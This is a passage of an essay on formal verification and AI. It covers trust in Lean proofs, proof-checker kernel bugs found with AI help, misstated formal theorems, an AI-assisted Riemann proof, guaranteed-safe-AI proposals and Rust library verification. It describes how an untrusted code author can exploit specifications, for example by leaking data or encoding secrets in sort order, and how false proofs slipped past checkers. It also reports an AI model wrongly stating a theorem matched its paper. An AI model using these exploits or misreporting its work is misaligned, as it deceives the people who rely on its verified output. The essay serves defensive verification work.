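| Environment model | The theorem describes a machine that nobody has | Tests on the real machine |
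| Specification | The program does something nobody wanted | People who know what the program is for |

*What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny, tests several of these faults with six deceptive Lean files, all of which compiled. Two used an extra axiom or an unfinished proof, and Lean's list of axioms exposed them. One switched the kernel off, and checking the proof again exposed it. The other three changed what the terms meant. For example, one redefined the plus sign, and another defined prime numbers to include 1. Every automatic check accepted these three, and only someone who read the definitions would have noticed the changes.

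Lean's standard axioms are a smaller worry. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares them with standard set theory plus the assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. The two systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, and such statements can express nearly anything people want to prove about programs.

### When the author exploits the specification

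A specification that is good enough for an honest programmer may not be good enough for an untrusted model. This function satisfies even the strictest sorting specification given earlier:

```
sort(a):
    r = the values of a, in order
    send a copy of a to another computer
    return r
```

The result is right, but the customers' data is gone. Few people would think to forbid this in the specification, because no honest programmer would write code that does it.

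A function that is forbidden to contact other computers can still leak secrets in subtler ways. If it sorts customers by surname, it can list ten people called Smith in 3,628,800 different orders, more than enough to encode any six-digit access code for somebody who later sees the list. The specification could prevent this by requiring the Smiths to keep their original order. In general, code from an untrusted author needs a specification that leaves as little freedom as possible and limits what the program may do besides returning a result.

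### How checkers protect against a dishonest proof

Proof assistants rely on a small kernel to check proofs, so mistakes in the rest of the software can't produce false theorems. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark says a basic checker can be written in 300 lines of Python. A small checker is easier to read and test, and other people can write their own versions in different programming languages.

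*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. The person who wants the theorem writes its statement in one file, without a proof. The untrusted author supplies a second file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator checks that the statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it.

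Reservoir, Lean's package directory, lists conditions for relying on the result, including that everything the first file imports is trustworthy and that the user has not compiled the untrusted file before the check. Lean files can run programs while they compile, so a hostile one could tamper with the computer before the check begins.

A second proof checker, like a second code reviewer, greatly reduces the risk of accidental errors if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. But it may not stop an author who knows a bug in each checker and writes a proof that exploits both.

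### The Lean kernel bugs of 2026

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published such a proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you keep halving a number when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was bogus, but Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

De Moura (2026) explains what went wrong in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define new kinds of data, and one definition can contain another. The kernel rewrote such nested definitions in a simpler form before checking them. The rewriting dropped any part of a definition that had no effect on the data itself, so the kernel never checked that part. Putting nonsense there led to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

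Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug that let through the kind of nonsense in Kumar's file. The bug had been public for about a week. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. According to the release notes (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026), the bug worked even against Comparator.

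The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol a week earlier, although Comparator did protect against that one. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used AI to search for more. Nanoda rejected every false proof from his first batch of bugs, but it accepted a false proof that exploited a bug fixed in August, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports.

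Some bugs were outside the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found a flaw in how Lean splits up text and used it to make Lean's editor show the marks for a proved theorem beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created Lean's rival Isabelle, drew a harsh lesson from the Collatz episode. He wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Selsam's first batch soon included several such cases, though they came from a deliberate search for bugs. Paulson also argued that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle builds complicated kinds of data from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a false theorem. This is tedious for the developers, but the Collatz bug was in the sort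 of feature that Isabelle keeps out of its kernel.

Lean's developers responded mainly by proving a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from sets, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

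Relying on the proof about con-leche also means trusting the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof, and Lean's compiler and runtime, which turn con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A bug would have to occur in both languages' compilers to affect both versions. People now rely on this AI-written checker because of its proof.

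The bugs show that AI can break proof checkers as well as write proofs for them. But nobody seems to have caught an AI agent cheating this way on its own initiative. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that every attempt he has seen came from an agent someone had asked to look for bugs.

### Formal statements that prove something else

A better proof checker doesn't help if the theorem it checks is the wrong one. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The three contained a sign error and did not include Lean code.

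In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at the 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, proves a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "verified" made that mistake themselves.

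Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before believing that Lean has checked a theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied them to its own website, and they come to roughly this:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement using only the accepted axioms?
4. Does an independent checker agree?

Six checkers accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files. But 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved, and two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean.

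Buzzard illustrates the first question with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says `aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ` for all natural numbers `a`, `b` and `c` when `n ≥ 3`. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement.

Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misleading version amounts to this:

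```
for every even n ≥ 6 there are primes p and q with (p + q) − n = 0
```

In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. So `p = q = 3` works for every `n`, because 6 − 20, for example, is 0. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof because the statement is true, although it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

Experts who read statements carefully also miss errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers. They reviewed each version in depth, but an audit by Claude and GPT models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. Seven of the papers themselves had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

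As part of the audit, the models had to look for unexpectedly easy proofs or disproofs, since a hard theorem with a two-line proof has probably been misstated. The same check works for software, where the empty list exposed a flaw in the first sorting specification.

AI-written statements are now fairly accurate. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts checked 494 statements that an AI system had translated from 20 research papers and found 473 (95.7%) faithful. But the translations of 7 papers contained at least one unfaithful statement. If software specifications of similar length had errors as often, about a third would contain a mistake, and every proof would still pass.

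The amount that people have to read varies enormously. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. Understanding its Lean statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, which would take one person about 112 hours at the 50 lines an hour assumed earlier for difficult definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. The theorem lists every group of a certain kind, so a wrong definition would probably have made it false. Software specifications rarely have this advantage, because most allow so many different programs that a specification with a small error can still be satisfied.

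Tools can at least find the relevant definitions. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces what each of 201 theorems in OpenAI's release depends on. One paper in the release says that a two-dimensional geometric object exists, but its Lean theorem doesn't require the object to be two-dimensional. OpenAI's notes mention the omission, but its Astra model, which had access to the whole project, reported that the theorem matched the paper. A reader could have found the problem by reading 24 of the 4,550 definitions.

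### Believing a proof that nobody has read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean and was released without a paper. At 400 lines an hour, one person working full-time would take about 21 years to read it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the real figure was 60,000.

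A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. The communities had good reasons, which correspond to Buzzard's four questions.

The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had checked it before this proof existed. In ordinary notation it says:

```
for every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0:
    if s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …,
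    then the real part of s is 1/2
```

Here `ζ` is the Riemann zeta function, which is also defined in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, its Rust version and several checkers written by other people then accepted the proof. They checked an exported copy that contained only the proof, so hostile code in the original files could not interfere.

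Claude wrote both the proof and con-leche, which would be worrying if con-leche had been the only checker. But a false proof would have been accepted only if bugs had let it through several programs, written by different people in different languages, including two that come with proofs of their own. An error is far more likely in a long human proof that a few referees have read.

The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why. Official recognition will take longer because the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize requires formal publication and at least two years of public scrutiny (虎嗅网, *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证*, 2026).

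### Whether this answers De Millo and colleagues

Nobody had read the Riemann proof, but mathematicians had better grounds for believing it than for believing many published theorems. It is a strong counterexample to the argument by De Millo and colleagues that nobody could rationally believe a proof that nobody had read.

They were right in one respect, because people still had to do a lot of work together before anybody believed the result. People checked the statement, compiled the code on their own machines and compared the results of different checkers. This is also a social process, but it examines the parts around the proof instead of the proof itself.

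In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes that he believes theorems checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He would claim to know that a result is true only after studying the proof and convincing himself.

This is a serious loss for mathematics, since mathematicians read proofs largely for their ideas. People are already trying to recover the ideas in the Riemann proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into 14 parts and links them to the code. The loss is much smaller for software, because people who use a payroll program, for example, don't want to study its proof.

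The Riemann case is less encouraging about specifications. Mathematicians have studied the hypothesis for more than 160 years, and many of them would notice if its statement in Lean were wrong. The specification of a company's payroll program might have only one careful reader, or none if AI wrote it. With proof checkers, people no longer need to read proofs, so the complaint about a lack of readers now applies to specifications.

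### Actions, advice and forecasts

Some actions by AI agents can also carry proofs. In *Return of the Theorem* (2026), the programming-language designer Erik Meijer proposes that agents write their plan as a small program, which a solver checks against formal rules before they take any action. His example is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for one dollar.

Under Meijer's scheme, the dealer first writes down the lowest price for each model. The agent's plan then amounts to a table of customers, models and prices. The solver searches for a row that breaks the rules, finds the one-dollar sale, and rejects the plan, whether the AI model was careless or a customer had manipulated it. The agent can then write another plan with almost no effort.

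Someone still has to write the rules and get them right. A plan can also follow every rule and still be bad. A plan that sells no cars breaks no rule, like Eisele's shop that refuses every order. This approach works best for actions whose harm is easy to define, such as spending money above a limit, reading files without permission or sending private data outside the company.

For most of what people ask AI to do, a proof can't establish what they care about. A doctor who asks which of two drugs will suit a patient wants to know what will happen in the patient's body. A proof can show that a recommended dose is below a published limit, but not that the limit is safe for this patient. A proof can also show that the probabilities in a forecast add up to 100%, which is useful, but a consistent forecast can still be completely wrong. In both cases, proving more would require a mathematical model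 of the relevant part of the world.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build such models. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

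The guarantee could be probabilistic, for example that the probability of a certain kind of harm is below one in a million. As with code, the appeal is that nobody would have to understand or trust the AI system, only the three parts around it. The world model plays the role of the environment model in a software proof, but it has to cover far more than a processor and an operating system.

Tegmark, who helped write that proposal, favours a version that mostly avoids this difficulty. People would have the most powerful AI models turn what they know into ordinary programs with proofs, then use those programs rather than put the models in charge of anything. Tegmark says that if an AI researcher invented a new algorithm for flying to the space station, people would ask him to write the program, and then verify it, instead of asking him to steer the rocket.

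He reported in 2025 that, in one set of tests, AI could write both code and proof for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He expected rapid improvement, and the large proofs of 2026 support that prediction. It is less clear how much of a model's knowledge can become a program that people can specify. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows as models become more intelligent, but he offers no evidence. A model might be able to write a verified program for the rocket's engines but be unable to specify what makes a diagnosis good or a negotiation fair.

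Even simple control programs need a world model, and it can leave out what matters most. Suppose a program controls the gas heater and air vents in a house:

```
world model:    the next temperature depends on the current one,
                the weather, the heater and the vents
specification:  the temperature is always between 18 and 22 °C
program:        on very cold nights, run the heater and close the vents
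```

The program keeps the house warm, and the proof is valid. But if the heater is faulty, carbon monoxide builds up while the vents are closed and could kill the family. The world model has no variable for carbon monoxide, so the specification couldn't have forbidden the buildup.

Any heating engineer would add the missing variable, but it is much harder to list in advance everything that could go wrong when an AI system runs a laboratory or a company. A capable system makes this worse because it looks for unusual ways to reach its goal, and a model is most likely to be wrong about unusual actions.

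Andrew Dickson (2024) makes the general case against such guarantees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs work on systems with complete rules, and that biology and human behavior have no such rules. Even with perfect rules, a prediction would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which nobody can collect for something as complicated as a human body. Hatfield-Dodds's objection, mentioned earlier, is similar.

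Dickson's argument is persuasive for the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases and the manipulation of whole populations. It is weaker for machines that engineers already model well. Aircraft designers can't predict every gust of wind, but they can say how strong a gust a wing will survive, and a proof based on such limits would be useful. Making proofs easier to produce does little to settle the disagreement, because the world model is the difficult part.

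Dickson also points out that proofs about software are easier to check than proofs about the physical world. Anyone can download a proof about a program, together with the exact code it describes, and check it on their own computer. A proof that a laboratory can't release a dangerous virus is worth little until somebody has visited the laboratory and confirmed that it matches the model used in the proof, and they would have to return whenever the equipment changed.

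## Verifying the Rust standard library and other shared open-source code

Anyone can check a software proof, so a library's users can share the cost of a single proof. If 10,000 programs rely on a library, a specification and proof that cost $100,000 come to $10 per program. Parsers and cryptographic code suit verification well, and many programs share them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests that cautious funders choose widely used projects of under 200,000 lines and plan from the start how people will adopt the result.

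The most ambitious shared effort aims to verify the standard library of the programming language Rust, which nearly every Rust program uses. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest verification campaign reported for a software library. *Surveying the Rust Verification Landscape* (2024) had already argued for starting with the standard library. The Rust Project, which develops the language, considers the library an ideal target because a flaw in it would affect many programs and because it contains a lot of "unsafe" code.

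### Why a memory-safe language needs unsafe code

Rust's compiler prevents memory errors by enforcing rules that also reject some correct code, including much of what a standard library has to do, such as managing memory through raw addresses. Programmers can mark such code `unsafe`, which permits five extra operations. The compiler still checks everything else, but programmers must ensure that these operations are safe, and they usually explain why they are safe in a comment that no tool checks.

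The standard library has about 7,500 unsafe functions and another 3,000 safe functions that use unsafe code internally. A mistake in any of them can corrupt memory even in a program whose author wrote no unsafe code. Cook and colleagues count 18 publicly registered security flaws in the library. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* (Le Blanc and Lam, 2025) counts more than 20 and reports that all of them appear to involve unsafe code.

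### An unsafe function and its contract

The library's unsafe function `get_unchecked` reads a cell of an array but skips Rust's usual range check to save time. In simplified form:

```
get_unchecked(a, i):
    requires:  i < n, where n is the length of a
    return the value in cell i, without checking i
```

The "requires" line is the function's contract, though contracts can also include postconditions. It doesn't need to exclude negative values of `i`, because the type already does. Without the line, nobody could prove the function safe, because a call with `i = n` would read past the end of the array. The line makes that proof easy, but whoever verifies the calling code must then show that each call meets the condition.

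Rust's own binary search is one of these callers. For the version of binary search given at the beginning, with the midpoint line corrected, the argument is short:

```
at the start of every pass:   0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n − 1
mid lies between lo and hi,   so mid ≤ n − 1 < n
```

The search can therefore skip the check on every pass and still never read outside the array.

Other contracts are much harder to write. The function `from_raw_parts` takes a memory address and a length and treats the memory there as an array. The address must be suitable for the data type, which is easy to state as a condition. Every element must also already hold a valid value, which is harder to state because it depends on what the program did earlier as well as on the two arguments.

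A postcondition wouldn't help with a badly aligned address either. Rust treats creating an array at such an address as an error, so the error occurs before the function returns. Cook and colleagues found this problem throughout the core of the library and conclude that specification languages need a way to state conditions in the middle of a function.

### A contest for proofs

Amazon's cloud business and the Rust Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, launched a contest in November 2024 to verify the Rust standard library. Each challenge names a part of the library, the assumptions a proof may make, the criteria for success and a cash reward. Anyone can submit a solution, and a committee reviews it. Under the rules in *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*, a solution may not change what the library does when it runs unless Rust's developers adopt the change themselves.

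By March 2026 the project had published 29 challenges and received more than 450 pull requests from at least 21 outside contributors at four institutions. Cook and colleagues don't say how many challenges had been solved, but they report that neither of the two on concurrency, where proof could add the most beyond testing, had an accepted solution. The RustConf (2026) programme includes a September talk to announce the latest winners.

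The contest accepts four tools because no single one can handle the whole library. Kani and ESBMC use solvers to examine every path through a function. Flux adds conditions to types, such as a number staying within a range. VeriFast tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, which suits data structures with many pointers. Four more tools (Verus, Creusot, KRust and RAPx) were under review as of the Rust Foundation's 2026 status report, *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*.

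One solved challenge, which covered 565 intrinsics for special processor instructions, involved testing but no proof. An intern at Cryspen wrote models of the intrinsics and compared the models with the real functions on random inputs, as Cryspen's *Formally Specifying and Testing the Rust Standard Library* describes. The testing exposed bugs in two intrinsics, but it offers less assurance than the word "verification" suggests.

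### How much of the library has a proof

During the first 16 months, contributors wrote 725 proof harnesses for Kani by hand. A harness is like a test, but it leaves the inputs as unknowns for a solver. For example, one library function shifts the bits of a 32-bit number by a given amount. Its harness leaves both numbers unknown, so Kani covers all 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 quintillion, at once.

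The number of handwritten contracts stopped growing around October 2025, with most of the library still untouched. Amazon's engineers then built Autoharness, which writes simple harnesses automatically. It produced 16,748, and Kani verified 11,970 of them:

| Kind of function | In the library | Verified with Autoharness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | about 7,500 | 806 | 11% |
| Safe, with unsafe code inside | about 3,000 | 970 | 32% |
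| Other safe functions | about 23,500 | 10,194 | 43% |
| All | 33,955 | 11,970 | 35% |

The total seems to include 3,246 functions that belong to Kani itself. Without them, the overall share would be 39%.

Both figures overstate the project's progress, because coverage is lowest for the functions that most need it. Even among the 806 unsafe functions, 622 passed without any stated precondition. Such a function may be harmless however a program calls it, or it may cause a kind of harm that Kani can't detect. Cook and colleagues treat these 622 as candidates for closer inspection. Including the handwritten work, the project has checked 989 functions against contracts, or about 3% of the library.

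Kani also checks only for certain errors, such as reading outside an array or using memory before the program has stored a value there. It doesn't detect data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordinating, or violations of Rust's rules about several pointers to the same data, and it doesn't prove that code terminates. It does check whether it has followed each loop to the end, so a pass covers every input the harness allows.

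The largest gap is in generic functions, which work on many types of data. Rust's compiler makes a separate copy of a generic function for each type a program uses. Autoharness skipped 9,635 generic functions because it can't determine which copies to examine. One of them is the library's binary search, which works on arrays of any type whose values can be put in order.

VeriFast can verify some generic code for every type at once. Researchers used it to prove that 19 functions of the standard library's linked list are safe, which implies that five others are safe too. Each item in the list is stored with the addresses of its neighbours, and the proof's central statement is that the list alone owns all its items. This rules out circular lists and items that belong to two lists, however long the lists are. The researchers had to rewrite small parts of the code for VeriFast, so another program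 checks that the rewritten version still covers everything the original can do.

### What the proofs found

The project has found no new memory-safety flaw in the library. It did find wrong results from the shift intrinsics, missing `unsafe` markers, incorrect safety comments and documentation that misstated when a function stops the program. Rust's developers have fixed all of these.

Cook and colleagues take the lack of new flaws as evidence that the library's existing tests work well. That is probably true of the functions they verified. But most unsafe functions, most generic data structures and all the difficult concurrent code still lack proofs, and flaws are most likely to remain there. Over three years, developers reported more than 74 bugs that broke Rust's safety guarantees. Unlike the Rust proofs, the proofs about 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries led to the discovery of hundreds of bugs,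 even though those libraries had been fuzzed for years.

AI has contributed little to the Rust results. Autoharness, which accounts for most of them, is an ordinary program. The team has tried using language models to turn safety comments into contracts, which could be the quickest way to cover thousands of unsafe functions. But people still have to review each contract, and nobody has systematically measured how accurate the contracts are. The project also found that some of the comments are wrong, and a model that translates a wrong comment faithfully will produce a wrong contract.

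Google's zerocopy, another widely shared Rust library that depends on unsafe code, lets programs treat raw bytes as structured data without copying them. Lean's presentation describes Anneal, a tool for such code that lets developers write Lean specifications in a function's documentation comments. If Anneal can't inspect an unsafe operation, the developer states what the operation needs and guarantees, and the proof assumes this is correct. Anneal is meant for AI agents, and Google's agent Antigravity has used it to write unsafe Rust and prove the code sound.

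### Verified code that people already use

Cryptography is further along because users see no change when verified code replaces unverified code that follows the same standard. Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python all include code from the verified library HACL*, and Chrome uses verified arithmetic from Fiat-Crypto. Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Lean, according to *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?*. Verified Garbage provides an adapter for rustls, a Rust library for encrypted connections, so programs that use rustls could switch to the experimental library with little work.

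According to Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, most bugs in libraries like OpenSSL are memory errors, wrong results or leaks through side channels such as timing, and proofs can eliminate whole classes of these bugs from large parts of a library.

Verifying a whole protocol that people already use is harder. WireGuard, which encrypts connections between computers, is part of the Linux kernel and secures many private networks and industrial control systems. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a plan to verify the roughly 1,200 lines of code that set up a WireGuard connection. Galois will use Rocq, while the AI company Math Inc. attempts the same task in Lean. They want to prove that the code follows the protocol and is memory-safe. The research organisation RAND is funding the work.

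At the pace of the seL4 proof, 1,200 lines would take nearly three person-years, but the two companies hope to need only days or weeks. If they fail, they will publish an account of what stopped them. Neither seems to have announced a result yet.

Large programs such as Python are still far from being verified. By November 2026, Andrews and Zhang's Lean copy of CPython covered 16% of the code they wanted to check, but only 10% of the core that runs Python programs.

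### Theorem's estimate for a whole software collection

Theorem has estimated the cost of verifying the package collection of Nix, a system for building and installing software that records exactly which other packages each package needs. Theorem puts the cost for OpenSSL at about $220,000, or $14 for each of the roughly 16,000 packages that depend on it. Verifying 95% of the collection's machine code by the end of 2027 would cost an estimated $134 million.

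The $14 figure is a good argument for starting with shared code, but it assumes one proof is equally useful to all 16,000 packages. If the proof covers only certain sequences of calls, as the OSS-Fuzz proofs do, a package that calls OpenSSL in another way gets less protection. OpenSSL also releases new versions several times a year. If a tenth of the proof has to be redone each time, four releases would add $88,000 a year.

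The larger figure depends on how quickly proofs get cheaper. Theorem expects the recent trend to continue, with costs halving every two months. Over the fourteen months to the end of 2027, that is seven halvings:

```
halving every 2 months:  2^(14/2) = 2⁷   = 128 times cheaper
halving every 4 months:  2^(14/4) = 2³·⁵ ≈ 11 times cheaper
```

Suppose the $134 million prices all the work at the rate reached at the end. The same work would then cost about $17 billion at the starting price, and a slower trend would change the bill considerably:

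| Costs halve every | Proof gets cheaper by | Cost of the same work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 128 times | $134 million |
| 3 months | 25 times | $680 million |
| 4 months | 11 times | $1.5 billion |
| 6 months | 5 times | $3.4 billion |

The total cost depends as much on when the work is done as on how fast prices fall. If a funder spread the work evenly over the fourteen months, the average price would be about 26 times the final one, and the total would be $3.5 billion even with costs halving every two months. On these assumptions, the cheapest plan is to wait until December 2027 and do everything at once, but that is hardly practical and would leave the code unprotected until then.

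There are also reasons to doubt the trend itself. It measures how fast agents finish proofs, and running more copies of an agent at once can speed up a proof without making it cheaper. It is also based on proofs that were possible early on, and the last packages needed to reach 95% will probably be harder.

*Patching all security relevant open source software* roughly estimates the cost of a related task, having AI fix every exploitable flaw in the open-source code behind the internet. Its middle figure is $1.9 billion, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion. The task is different and the range is too wide to refute Theorem, but the estimate suggests that anyone planning a budget should treat $134 million as optimistic. Starting with the few hundred most widely used libraries would be worthwhile even if the trend slowed, because each proof would serve so many users.

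### Whether maintainers will accept the patches

When an attempted proof leads to a patch, the volunteers who maintain the library have to decide whether to accept it. Theorem has offered to verify open-source projects for free, but maintainers would still need time to review the patches.

Maintainers seem to welcome fixes they can easily check. Cryspen sent Rust's developers the exact tests that failed, which helped them quickly agree that there was a bug and accept the fix. A report saying only that a proof had failed would have been much less convincing.

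The number of reports is a bigger problem. To find the 55 or so serious bugs among those that Andrews and Zhang reported for Python, somebody has to sort through more than 360 lesser ones. Anthropic (2026) pays outside security firms to do some of this sorting by checking what Claude finds before they privately notify maintainers. But people have not kept up. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* cites a July 2026 survey of more than 80 American security leaders, in which 37% said their biggest obstacle was finding more flaws than they could fix.

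A proof could make a patch easier to accept if it also showed what the patch doesn't change. Maintainers have much less to review if they know that a fix changes the result only for files that used to crash the program. Anthropic and Theorem rewarded Claude for proving such statements, but it isn't yet clear how much weight maintainers will give these proofs.

### Who keeps the proofs up to date

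Accepting a proof is a longer commitment than accepting a patch, because the proof may need repair when the code changes. The Rust project keeps its proofs in a separate copy of the library, so Rust's developers can change the original without repairing the proofs, but the copy falls behind. In March 2026, Cook and colleagues reported results for a version from October 2025, and Rust releases a new version every six weeks.

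Kani's proofs take relatively little work to maintain because nobody has to write them out. When the code changes, the solver runs again, and people step in only if a contract has to change or the solver gets stuck. But Amazon's engineers had to make Kani compile the library almost four times as fast before it was practical to run thousands of proofs after each change. VeriFast's proofs take more work because people also have to update the annotations.

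Cook and colleagues want the contracts and proofs to move into the original library, where maintaining them would be part of normal development. Rust's developers took a step towards this by accepting contracts as an experimental feature of the language. The work took longer than the team had planned because even simple technical changes stalled when the people affected had not been involved early, and legal agreements with other institutions took months.

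Projects whose proofs come from AI also risk depending on one company's model. *libshrincs* (2026), which describes a cryptographic library in C with a machine-checked security proof, warns that no production library should maintain its proofs this way. If the company withdrew the model or raised its price, volunteers might be left with proofs they could neither understand nor repair. The library's developer had not yet tested whether models with freely available weights could do this work. Memory was also a limit, since a machine with 64 GB could often run Rocq for only one agent at a time.

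Maintainers may not have to be involved in proving crash-freedom. Nobody has to write the theorem, so a company or foundation could prove each new release crash-free and publish the verified copy for users to compare with their own. This wouldn't work for most of Rust's unsafe functions, because their maintainers are the ones who know what conditions the functions require.

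## How static typing, memory-safe languages and fuzzing became common

Google's OSS-Fuzz has provided a comparable service for fuzzing since 2016. It covers more than 1,300 open-source projects for free, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. Fuzzing was already 28 years old when the service began. Static typing and memory-safe languages also worked long before most programmers who needed them used them. How these three methods spread is some of the best evidence about whether formal verification will spread too.

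### Types for JavaScript

Static typing means checking type safety before a program runs. Compilers for other languages had done this for decades when web developers began writing large programs in JavaScript, which doesn't do it. If a JavaScript program adds a number to a piece of text, JavaScript turns the number into text and joins the two. Gao, Bird and Barr, in *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), give an example much like this one:

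```
function add(x, y) { return x + y; }
add(3, "0")      gives "30"

function add(x: number, y: number) { return x + y; }
add(3, "0")      gives an error before the program runs
```

The second version is in TypeScript, an extension of JavaScript that Microsoft released in 2012. Existing JavaScript code mostly works in TypeScript, so a team can convert one file at a time. If nobody has declared a value's type and TypeScript can't infer it, the value gets the type `any`, which largely turns off checking for it. A half-converted program still runs, and the team already gets some of the benefit.

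In GitHub's *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era* (2025), Anders Hejlsberg, TypeScript's lead architect, recalls that he would have been happy if a quarter of JavaScript programmers had taken an interest in the language. TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025, 13 years after its release.

To measure how many bugs type checking could catch, Gao and colleagues randomly chose 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects. They went back to the code just before each fix and added types to the faulty part. TypeScript reported an error for 60 of the bugs, or 15%. Flow, a similar tool from Facebook, also caught 60. An earlier version of TypeScript, which lacked the stricter checks for missing values, would have caught only 38.

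Catching each bug in TypeScript took an average of 2.4 extra words or symbols. The researchers knew where the bugs were, so a team starting from untyped code would have to write far more. But the 15% figure probably understates the benefit of types, because the bugs studied had already reached shared code, often after testing and review. Types also catch many mistakes before anyone else sees them.

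A 2022 comparison of whole projects, also titled *To Type or Not to Type*, found no such benefit. Bug fixes made up an average of 20.6% of the changes in TypeScript projects and 12.6% in JavaScript projects. Teams may choose TypeScript for more complicated programs, so this doesn't show that types cause bugs. But it suggests that other things affect the number of bugs more than types do.

AI has probably helped typed languages spread, because an agent can write the types itself and correct its code as soon as the compiler reports an error. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) cites a study in which 94% of the compilation errors in AI-written code were type errors. The figure covers only errors that compilers report, so it doesn't mean that types catch 94% of AI's bugs.

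GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* reports that the number of TypeScript contributors on GitHub grew by 66% in 2025, compared with 25% for JavaScript. But the number of Python contributors grew by 49%, and Python doesn't require types. AI is not driving everybody to typed languages, though Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has an interest in saying that it is.

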